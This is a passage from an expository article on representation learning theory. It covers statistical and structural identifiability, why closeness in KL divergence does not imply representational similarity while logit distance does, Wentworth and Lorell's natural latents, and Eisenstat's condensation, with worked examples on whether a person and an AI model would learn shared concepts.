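A linear transformation can still mix every latent with every other. Two networks could also agree without either matching the latents that produced the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability and agreement with the true latents structural identifiability. They prove that a network that reconstructs its input perfectly will nearly recover the true latents after independent component analysis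 (ICA), provided that the latents are independent and not normally distributed, and that the process producing the data roughly preserves distances. They also tested ICA on four image datasets with known factors, using a score that measures how well each learned latent tracks a single factor. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65. This is a best case, because the researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings.

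### When predictions nearly agree

Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while their internal vectors are far from any linear transformation of each other. Ordinary training minimises a loss that differs from KL divergence only by a constant, so two almost perfectly trained models can also have internal vectors this different.

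KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outcomes. Suppose one model, given a picture of a cat, assigns "cat" a probability of 0.999, "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, while another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0025 bits. But the first model rates "dog" nine times as likely as "truck", and the second does the reverse, so they may arrange these categories very differently internally.

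Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that differ in this way and made them increasingly confident. The KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their internal vectors, after the best linear matching, stayed near 0.001. The researchers also trained pairs of image classifiers with only two internal dimensions. In one pair, the first network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the second placed them between cars and horses. These two networks performed similarly, with losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

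Other measures of closeness avoid the problem. The 2025 paper introduced one based on how differences in log-probability vary, and the follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler one. Logits are the scores a network converts into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root mean square difference between two models' logits. It gives unlikely outcomes the same weight as likely ones. If the distance is small enough, one model's internal vectors must be close to a linear transformation of the other's.

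If every outcome has probability at least τ > 0, a small KL divergence limits the logit distance, but only very loosely. The squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The researchers then tested what one network learns from another. They trained teacher networks to classify pictures of birds and to represent an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. They then trained student networks only on the teachers' class outputs. The table gives the students' accuracy on the classes and the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict the attribute from the students' internal vectors.

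| Network | Bird class | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% |

Guessing the attribute would give 3%. The first student classified birds at least as well as its teacher, but a linear probe could find almost none of the concept in it. Nielsen and colleagues have not tested language models, and they acknowledge that other researchers often find similar vectors in networks trained in the ordinary way. Something besides the loss, perhaps the training process, may make networks converge.

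Near agreement is less of a problem under stronger assumptions about the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that trains a network to represent related observations similarly. If the true latent variables are normally distributed, a nearly optimal network recovers them up to a rotation, and the error shrinks to zero as training approaches the optimum.

### A person and a text-trained model

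The theorem about equal next-token probabilities applies to two language models but not to a model and a person, because people don't produce a probability for every token from a vector of fixed size. The results on KL divergence show that even if a person's guesses about the next word closely matched a model's, we could conclude little about the concepts behind those guesses.

Theorems about recovering true latents are more promising, because they do not require both learners to have the same data. If a person recovers the latents from sights and sounds, and a model recovers the same ones from text, each up to relabelling and an invertible function, then each of the person's concepts will translate into one of the model's. But each learner has to meet the theorem's conditions separately.

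Human and AI learners both get varied data. A person moves between places, people and times of day, and a model reads texts by many authors on many subjects. Neither is likely to have concepts that are independent within each class. People can also intervene, for example by pushing a cup off a table, while a model trained only on text relies on descriptions of such interventions.

The condition that observations determine the latents is hard to meet for both people and models, and probably harder for models, since a sentence leaves out most of the scene it describes. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax this condition for text. They assume that discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token, and prove that a model's vector is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of every combination of concept values, given the context.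 The approximation is good only when the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, and Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent or tone may not show in the words. The theorem alone also does not guarantee that each concept can be recovered from the vector, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a model's vector typically has thousands of dimensions.

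The two learners' data could also satisfy structural diversity for different concepts. A child who has lifted a large empty box and a small full one knows that size doesn't determine weight. A model can learn this too, but only from text that mentions it, and people seldom write down what they expect every reader to know.

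## Latents that any other learner's model must contain

Ada may want Ben's latents to determine the value of one of hers even if she knows little about how his model works. The identifiability theorems help only if Ben's model meets their assumptions, such as having independent latents. Wentworth and Lorell worked out what Ada can guarantee by choosing her own latent well, while assuming much less about Ben's latents. Her latent has to be a natural latent, meaning that it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

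### The two conditions

Suppose Ada and Ben make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of coin tosses or two patches of a photograph. They may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent, or a set of latents treated as one, that accounts for everything the two observables have in common.

This last requirement is mediation. A latent Λ mediates if the observables are independent given its value:

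P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ).

A coin's bias mediates between two batches of tosses, for example. A latent is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can work out from any one of several small patches.

Both conditions can hold approximately. The redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the entropy left in the latent after a learner sees one observable. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits by which learning one observable would reduce the entropy of the other when the latent is already known.

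The temperature of a gas nearly satisfies both conditions. A cube of air a thirtieth of a millimetre across holds about a trillion molecules, and their speeds determine the temperature to within a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Any other such cube in the container would give nearly the same figure, so the temperature is redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, the detailed states of two well-separated cubes should be nearly independent given the temperature, so the temperature also mediates between them.

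### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that every mediating latent M determines every redundant latent R. The proof takes four steps in the exact case.

1. Fix a value of M. The observables X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. It follows that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, since each depends on only one observable.
3. But both are equal to R. If R has probability q of taking some value, the probability that both take it is q × q by independence, and also q because they are the same variable. So q² = q, and q is 0 or 1.
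4. Once M is fixed, R therefore has only one possible value, which makes R a function of M.

The approximate version adds up the errors:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

To see why, suppose a learner knows M but is still unsure about R. Seeing X₁ may remove some of that uncertainty, and whatever remains is at most H(R | X₁). Any information X₁ adds about R that is also available from X₂ counts towards the mediation error, and any that is missing from X₂ is at most H(R | X₂).

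*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the idea, leaves open whether a small remaining entropy means that a learner could guess the latent correctly. It does, because a standard inequality shows that if H(R | M) is ε bits, the best guess of R from M is wrong at most a fraction ε/2 of the time.

Now suppose Ada's latent is natural. Because it is redundant and Ben's latents mediate, it is a function of his latents, whatever else they contain. Her latent also mediates, so it determines any redundant latent of Ben's. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

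### The converse

Ada can guarantee that her latent is a function of Ben's, whichever latent he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. Ben could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. The guarantee must cover this choice, so Ada's latent must be a function of X₁. Ben could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. This argument assumes that Ada's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent but carries no information.

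The converse depends on allowing Ben to have very odd models. Natural latents are necessary only when Ada can assume nothing about Ben's model beyond mediation. In the example of the pupils' marks, verbal ability was not redundant, because it can't be inferred from an arithmetic mark. But by Comon's theorem, Ada and Ben can still translate it if the abilities aren't normally distributed and both explain the marks as linear mixtures of independent latents.

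Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and its successor explains everything those parts have in common. Any natural latent of the old theory over those parts is then a function of the new theory's latents, even if nobody has yet thought of the new theory.

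### The median of 1,000 tosses

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, meaning that they are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines the first batch's median, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty.

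We can check that figure roughly. The second batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is seriously uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 1/2, which has a prior probability of 0.06. In those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

If both redundancy errors are set to 0.058, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the errors is actually zero, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, and someone who knew the bias could guess the first median correctly almost 99% of the time.

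The theorem also applies to the urn learner, whose model has no hidden bias. The second batch of draws depends on the first only through the contents of the urn when the second batch begins, so those contents mediate between the two batches. They must therefore determine the median, and they do, because they show how many reds were drawn in the first batch.

The median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share 2.9 bits once the median is known. A finer summary of the first batch would mediate better, but it would be harder to reproduce from the second batch. The table shows the results of sorting the first batch's proportion of heads into equal bands.

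| Summary of the first batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands (the median) | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Four bands | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Ten bands | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| A hundred bands | 2.8 | Under 0.1 |

Larger batches of tosses don't remove this trade-off. With the best choice of bands, the two errors still add up to a little over one bit, while the shared information keeps growing, to about 8.9 bits for batches of a million. A coin's bias is therefore close to natural only relative to the information it carries, and the same is true of the temperature of a gas. Ada can be confident that Ben's model contains a coarse version of either quantity, but the last digits may have no counterpart in his model.

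### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent given that shared value. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of ten random bits that share their first five bits and are otherwise independent. The five shared bits are a natural latent.

Many pairs of related observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a witness's report of it, which is wrong 10% of the time. If a latent were redundant, it could be computed from the toss alone, as f₁(X₁), or from the report alone, as f₂(X₂), and the two results would always match. A report of heads can follow either heads or tails, so f₁(heads) and f₁(tails) must both equal f₂(heads). The latent is therefore a constant, and a constant can't mediate between the toss and the report because they aren't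 independent.

A witness who was wrong only 1% of the time would cause the same problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) therefore describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects". In its example, two people watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Any noise in the feeds makes the contents of the room at best an approximate natural latent for them, even though the contents seem an obvious choice.

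Approximate natural latents are easier to find than exact ones. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) calculates the errors of two simple latents that exist for any pair of observables. A constant has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is all the information the observables share. A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is H(X₁ | X₂). If X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a record of it that is wrong 1% of the time, the copy's total error is 0.08 bits, which is small compared with the one bit it carries. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the copy's error is 0.47 bits and the constant's is 0.53, so neither is a good approximation.

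*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains that these results have a precedent in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner's classical measure of what two variables have in common is the entropy of the largest redundant latent. Aaron Wyner's is the least information that a mediating latent must carry about them. For the witness who is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is zero, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

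### When predictions differ slightly

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Ada and Ben make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when their predictions differ.

Someone sends a random message of a million bits through a channel. Ada is almost certain that the output, X₂, is an exact copy of the input, X₁. Ben is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Ada's natural latent is the message, and Ben's is a constant. Each latent satisfies the conditions for a natural latent under its owner's model to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their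 latents differ by a million bits. The possible gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

Ada and Ben could settle this with a single test. If one output matched its input, Ben's odds that the channel works would go from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁵⁰. One commenter on the 2024 post doubted that the example was a problem, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how a researcher divides up the brain. The commenter also suggested that a realistic learner would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis. Ada and Ben would then have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applied. This seems a reasonable solution, but it works only for learners who notice that their model is a mixture.

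Wentworth and Lorell also tried having each learner build a latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. Ada's and Ben's latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the messages, but what a given value of the latent implies about the messages differs by only about 100 bits on average. They proved a general bound for latents built this way but call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

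### An algorithmic version

In later replies to readers, they accepted that the theorem isn't always robust to small differences in predictions, and pointed to a version in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) that replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal learner whose universal prior favours simple programs.

The observables are now particular strings of bits. A string Λ mediates if Λ plus one extra string per observable can reproduce all the observables, and this combined description is about as short as possible. Λ is redundant if, for each observable separately, Λ plus one extra string is nearly the shortest description of that observable. As before, a mediator determines any redundant string, here in the sense that a short program can compute the redundant string from the mediator. The program's length depends on the approximation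 errors and grows only logarithmically with the length of the data.

Tiny mixtures cause no trouble here, because the conditions concern the messages, not anyone's forecasts. If two messages of a million bits each match, the message is a natural latent, whatever Ada and Ben expected. Learners with different universal priors can still use the theorem, but the difference between their priors, in bits, adds to the error.

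The post's title refers to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and says "One of those, please." The bartender checks by pointing to a picture on the menu, then brings what the customer expected. But the bartender might have sorted drinks by alcohol content while the customer sorted them by colour, in which case a customer who wanted a blue drink could have ended up with a pink one.

The theorem rules this out if the drinks fall into groups where drinks in the same group share a natural latent and drinks in different groups have nothing in common. There is only one way to form such groups, so two learners who look for them will find the same ones. Real drinks do have something in common, since all are liquids in containers, but this doesn't matter if both learners already know it and look only for what remains to be explained.

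The story assumes that the customer and the bartender see the same drinks and share the relevant background knowledge. The post calls the first assumption its "most egregious simplification". A person and an AI have seen different examples and know different things, so they may not find the same groups. Also, no computer can calculate the shortest programs, and the short translation program, though it exists, could take an impossibly long time to run.

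### Dividing the world into observables

Ada and Ben must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. Suppose someone tosses two coins, A and B, and writes down the results twice, in the order A, B, A, B. If the learners split the record into halves, each half contains both results, so the natural latent is the pair of results, which carries two bits. If they separate the odd positions from the even ones, one part contains only A's result and the other only B's. These parts are independent, so the natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

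Whether a latent is redundant also depends on how much data each observable contains. One toss reveals little about a coin's bias, so the bias is not redundant across single tosses, but it roughly is across large batches. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables into batches because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables increases.

Natural latents over different parts of the world can also describe different things. The features common to all cats are redundant across cats, while one cat's genome is redundant across that cat's cells. To compare concepts, two learners first need to find the parts of the world that each concept is about. Condensation, the subject of the next section, extends the approach from a single latent to a whole model.

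Learners don't have to share all their observables. An AI trained on radio signals or protein sequences can still meet the theorem's conditions for an ordinary room if it and a person make the same predictions about two parts of the room.

### What the other learner's latent contains

The assumption that Ben's latent mediates is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The observables only have to be independent given his latent under his own model. The assumption also covers all his latents together, so Ada doesn't need to know which of them make the observables independent. For example, when a language model reads a text from left to right, its predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through its internal activity at the end of the first half, including what it has stored about earlier tokens, so that activity mediates. If Ben's latents leave some of the relationship between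 the observables unexplained, each bit of mediation error adds one bit to the bound.

The assumption is easy to satisfy partly because Ben may use a copy of the data as his latent. A raw photograph of one side of a bicycle determines the bicycle's colour, but we would hardly say it contains the concept of colour. The theorem guarantees that a function from Ben's latent to Ada's exists, but the function may be too complicated for anyone to find. It could also combine thousands of Ben's variables, none of which means anything to Ada. An interpretability researcher using a linear probe might not find the concept, even though the theorem applies.

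Redundancy restricts Ada more than mediation restricts Ben. It rules out any latent that is still uncertain given only one part of the data. This may exclude many of the concepts people value, such as another person's wellbeing.

### Latents with private noise

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that, once a learner knows X₁, seeing X₂ gives no more information about the latent, and vice versa. A latent can meet this condition without being a function of the data. If it also satisfies mediation, it is a stochastic natural latent, or a deterministic one if it meets the stronger form of redundancy.

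A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggested temperature as an example. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples below a certain temperature. Once you know the mirror is foggy, looking at your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is below the threshold. The example works only if the mirror and your skin respond at about the same temperature.

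The difference matters for translation because Ada could add the result of a private die roll to a natural latent and still meet the weaker condition, but Ben's model couldn't contain the roll. In a discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem*, which offered a reward for a proof that such noise can always be removed, one reader described a latent whose first bit carries nearly all the useful information while the later bits are largely random. Keeping only the first bit would give a deterministic latent that is almost as good.

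In the exact case, removing the noise is easy. The observables fall into blocks, like the possible values of the five shared bits, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case is much harder. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found that one step could increase the error without limit, which invalidated the proof. Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true, because in extensive numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

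*Redux* (Lorell, August 2026) proves that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The proof was written with the help of AI models, in a language called Lean that lets a computer check each step. Readers soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. Another reader's calculation shows that the factor cannot be lower than 1.948.

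With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. For a coin's bias, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Doubling the number of tosses gives about half a bit of new information about the bias, so each of the two redundancy errors is about half a bit. The theorem then guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error under 96 bits, while two batches of 1,000 tosses share just 3.9 bits. In the table, ten bands give a total error of about 1.4 bits, far below that bound, so a tighter theorem would be valuable.

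The theorem limits the sum of the errors, and a comment on Lorell's post shows why it can't limit each one separately. In the example of the witness who is wrong 10% of the time, consider a stochastic latent that reveals the toss 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a constant and has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the toss less often.

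### Whether efficient learners would use natural latents

The theorem guarantees that Ben's latents contain the information in Ada's natural latent, but Ben may never represent that information separately. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that many learners would represent it separately, but they present these as intuitions, not theorems.

The first reason is that a natural latent is the smallest mediator. Suppose a learner sees the first of the two ten-bit strings that share five bits, and must later predict the second. If it can store only five bits, it does best to store the shared ones, in some encoding. The second reason is that a natural latent is the largest redundant latent. A learner that must reach the same conclusion whichever string is missing can rely only on the shared bits.

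Both arguments require the right kind of pressure on what a learner stores. A learner with room for ten bits could store the whole first string, and one with room for three would have to drop some of the shared bits. Which ones it dropped would depend on which predictions mattered most to it, so two such learners could end up with different concepts. Large neural networks have plenty of room, but training may still push them towards compact summaries. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of learners do converge on the same concepts, but researchers have to test this on trained systems.

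## Dividing a whole model into shared concepts

A natural latent describes what a set of observables has in common, but most models need many latents, some of which affect more observables than others. In a photograph of a street, the weather affects every patch, the colour of a bicycle affects a few, and the camera's noise affects each patch separately. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, gives conditions under which two learners will divide a whole model in the same way.

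### Filing information where it is needed

Each latent in the theory has a scope, which is the set of observables it applies to. There is one latent for every possible scope, so three observables have seven latents: one for each observable, one for each pair and one for all three. Most of the latents can be constants that carry no information. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together determine its value.

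Demski's (2025) review *Condensation* compares the latents to reference notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, aiming to keep the resulting pile small. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, saves the clerk from carrying the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

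The conditioned score measures the size of the pile in bits. For a set Q of observables, it is

score(Q) = Σ H(L_S | the latents above L_S),

where L_S is the latent with scope S, the latents above it are those whose scopes contain S and something more, and the sum covers every scope that overlaps Q. Each latent counts only for what it adds to the ones above it, because the clerk always fetches those too. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables in Q, since the latents have to reproduce them.

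*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three words are then each chosen at random from that topic (cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools). The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table shows the score under four ways of organizing these bits.

| Words asked about | Lowest possible score | Topic shared by all three | Each word filed separately | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | Everything in one latent |
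|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Only the first division reaches the minimum every time. Storing the words separately repeats the topic three times. If the topic's scope leaves out word 1, that word needs its own copy of the topic, and any question that involves both copies requires an extra bit. A single latent for everything is as compact as possible, but answering a question about one word requires retrieving the whole record.

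### When a perfect score is possible

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the minimum for every set of observables. Any excess comes from two sources, neither of which can be negative. The first is dependence between latents that the latents above them don't explain. For example, when the topic's scope leaves out word 1, two latents both carry the topic and no latent above them explains this dependence. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the latents after a learner sees the observables in Q. If one latent holds everything, for example, seeing word 1 leaves two of that latent's four bits unknown.

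Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions. Every observable must determine, on its own, all the latents whose scopes include it. The latents must also form a hierarchy in which, once a learner knows the latents above a given one, only those below it provide more information about it. The first division of the words meets both conditions. The word "dog" reveals both the topic and the choice within it, and the three choices are independent given the topic.

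Many sets of observables have no perfect condensation, and Demski points out that some don't even have an approximate one. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third observable records whether the coins match. Any two of these observables are independent, so a latent that each of them determined would have to be a constant. That leaves three separate latents of one bit each, for a total score of three bits. But any two of the observables determine the third, so the lowest possible score for all three is two bits. Every other division also exceeds the minimum by at least a sixth of a bit for some set of observables. Replacing each coin with 1,000 coins raises the excess to at least 166 bits.

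### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Ada and Ben both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Eisenstat proved that, for any scope, Ada's latent and all those above it together determine Ben's latent and all those above it, and vice versa.

The proof reuses the argument that a mediating latent determines every redundant one. For the scope that covers observables 1 and 2, a bundle is the latent with this scope together with the latents above it. Either observable alone determines Ada's bundle. In Ben's model, the latents that bear on observable 1 and those that bear on observable 2 share only his bundle, and the two groups are independent given that bundle. Ben's bundle therefore mediates between the two observables, so it determines Ada's. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that Ada's bundle determines Ben's. For larger scopes, the proof repeats this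 step, adding one observable at a time.

The theorem matches bundles of latents because individual latents need not match. Suppose three notes share a language, English or French, and the first two also share a mood, cheerful or gloomy, with even odds in each case. Anyone who reads a note can tell its language and, for the first two, its mood. Ada has one latent for all three notes, the language, and another for the first two, the mood. Ben has the same language latent, but his latent for the first two notes is whether they are "cheerful in English or gloomy in French". His scores are as good as Ada's because they are calculated with the language already known. Without the language, though, his latent gives no information about the mood. Much as with grue, the score does not favour Ada's version, but she and Ben can always translate between their versions by also using the broader latent,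 the language.

The agreement between natural latents is a special case of this theorem. Suppose Ada has an exact natural latent over some observables. She can file the latent under the full set of observables, file each observable under its own scope, and leave the other latents empty. The result is a perfect condensation. No latent lies above the natural latent, so it forms a bundle by itself. If Ben does the same with his natural latent, the theorem implies that the two latents determine each other. With an approximate natural latent, the construction still works but roughly doubles the error.

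One condensation can also contain many natural latents. If the observables in a group share nothing at narrower scopes, the latents that bear on the whole group jointly form a natural latent over it.

### Why cluster centres come out as concepts

Clustering shows how the score favours familiar concepts. Imagine 36 points on a map in four clusters, which form two groups. The learner knows which points belong together but not where they are. Suppose it takes 4 bits to locate a group, 3 bits to place a cluster's centre within its group and 2 bits to place a point around that centre. Assume that a single point is enough to identify its group's location and its cluster's centre. The table compares the scores of four models in bits.

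| Points asked about | Groups, centres and points | Centres and points | Points only | One latent for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 9 | 9 | 9 | 92 |
| Two in one cluster | 11 | 11 | 18 | 92 |
| Two in different clusters of one group | 14 | 18 | 18 | 92 |
| All 36 | 92 | 100 | 324 | 92 |

The first model reaches the minimum in every row. A learner without cluster centres describes the same centre again for every point, and one without groups repeats the group's location for each cluster. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model generates text, needs 9 bits for the first point but 92 for the last. So to score well on every question, a learner has to separate the centres from the points and the groups from the centres, as people do when they look at the map.

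The result depends on how much we can learn from a single point. If a cluster's points were spread as widely as the possible centres, one point would leave the centre very uncertain. The clusters might also share a shape, such as round, stretched to the left or stretched to the right. The shape bears on all 36 points, but we can learn almost nothing about it from one point, so assigning it to all of them can add as much as log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the score for one point.

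### Latents that need several observables

Few interesting latents can be fully determined from a single observation. In the example of the bag with two coins, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Storing the coin's identity as a concept shared by all the tosses takes 0.47 bits more than the minimum for a question about one toss, but less than 0.01 bits more for a question about ten. Treating the tosses as separate concepts takes only the minimum for one toss, but 4.3 bits more for ten. Neither division reaches the minimum in both cases, but the first is plainly the better description of a long series.

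In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski notes that the problem is worse in a version of the theory that uses strings of bits instead of probabilities. Recording a single toss takes a whole bit no matter how biased the coin is, so a latent for the bias saves no bits unless the learner groups several tosses into one observable.

Eisenstat's approximate theorem covers imperfect condensations. It gives an upper bound on the entropy that remains in one of Ada's latents given a chosen collection of Ben's. For each of Ben's latents left out of the collection, we measure the error in determining Ada's latent from the observables outside the omitted latent's scope, which are those it plays no part in. The bound is the sum of these errors and an error for any dependence that Ben's hierarchy fails to explain. A smaller collection gives a more precise translation, but a larger one can include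 information that Ben stores in neighbouring latents.

In July 2026 Eisenstat set out simpler conditions, called almost perfect condensation, that keep this bound small. There must not be too many latents, and the hierarchy must hold approximately. For some fixed number k, any set of observables that includes more than k from a latent's scope must also nearly determine that latent.

In Eisenstat's example, someone draws ten dice from a bag that holds many known kinds of biased die, throws each of the 45 possible pairs 1,000 times and records only the sums. A single sum reveals little about either die. But each die is paired with nine other dice and contributes to 9,000 sums, and a large enough share of these will almost always reveal its kind. The latents are the kinds of the ten dice, plus one latent for each sum to account for the randomness of the throw.

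Because any two dice have different partners, each contributes to 8,000 sums that do not involve the other. Their latents are therefore well separated as long as k is below 8,000. If two dice always appeared together, they would have the same scope and count as a single latent, and a learner could not tell which die was of which kind, however many sums it saw.

How closely two almost perfect condensations match depends on this separation. If Ada's latents and Ben's are both well separated, each of hers corresponds to one of his. If only Ben's are well separated, Ada's latents fall into groups, and each group corresponds to one of his. If neither set is well separated, a small number of Ben's latents still determines each of Ada's, and vice versa. Eisenstat has outlined these results without giving full proofs. The one-to-one match may need another assumption, for example that neither learner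 has superfluous latents.

### Scales that run together

Counting observables is a poor way to measure evidence when some of them lie close together. The colours of a hundred neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about the shape of a region than those of a hundred scattered points. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a test of whether a set of observables nearly covers a latent's scope, for example by having a point close to every part of the region. The theorem still holds, but someone has to choose the test, and two learners might choose differently.

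Scenes with objects inside objects are harder to handle. Suppose one latent gives the rough shape of a tree and another gives the details of a branch. To show that Ben's branch latent isn't needed to recover Ada's tree latent, we have to recover the tree from points outside the branch. This is easy if the branch is a twig, because the rest of the tree reveals the overall shape. But if the branch makes up a third of the tree, we can't work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, even though the branch is too small to count as the tree itself.

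A random walk has structure at every scale and is easier to analyse. Suppose someone takes 1,024 steps along a line, each one pace left or right at random, and the observables are the positions after each step. Ada's broadest latent is the position at step 512. Her next two are the positions at steps 256 and 768, and she keeps halving the intervals. Ben builds a similar hierarchy but makes his first cut at step 500. Both hierarchies hold exactly, because the steps before and after any known position are independent.

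None of Ada's latents matches Ben's position at step 500, but a few of them together come close.

| Ada's latents that Ben uses | Entropy left in the position at step 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 bits |
| Step 512 | 2.8 bits |
| Steps 512 and 496 | 1.8 bits |
| Steps 512, 496 and 504 | 1.5 bits |

With all three, Ben can place the walker to within a pace or two, whereas his typical error without them is about 22 paces. Ada and Ben have no reason to cut the walk at the same places, and neither set of cuts is more correct. Their concepts are still far from arbitrary, because anything Ben tracks at a large scale is nearly a function of a few things Ada tracks at a similar or slightly finer scale.

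Eisenstat leaves open whether other systems without a characteristic scale behave this way. One candidate is the Ising model of magnetism near its critical temperature, where large regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions with the same kinds of shapes. Physicists already describe such systems with averaged variables and have several schemes for choosing them, so a theorem about how two schemes correspond would be a good test of the theory. If everyday scenes are more like the random walk than the dice, a person and an AI could both divide a scene well, yet a concept the person expresses in one word could take three or four of the AI's latents to express.

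### Whether real learners fit the theory

Condensation assumes that Ada and Ben already have the same observables. Demski explains that they must agree that these variables exist but can disagree about their values. The variables might be instrument readings or concepts that both learners already use. A person and an AI that share some concepts could therefore use the theory to ask whether they will share others, though the theory doesn't provide the initial shared concepts.

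Demski also has doubts about the clerk. The score ignores the work of computing an answer from the notebooks, which may take a real learner far more effort than fetching them. The clerk also needs shared notebooks only if visitors ask several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, the clerk could keep a separate notebook for each answer. That would take up much more space, so Demski suggests a theory that penalizes both storage and retrieval. Brains and neural networks have limits on both, which makes this a more realistic source of pressure towards shared concepts, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to the same agreement.

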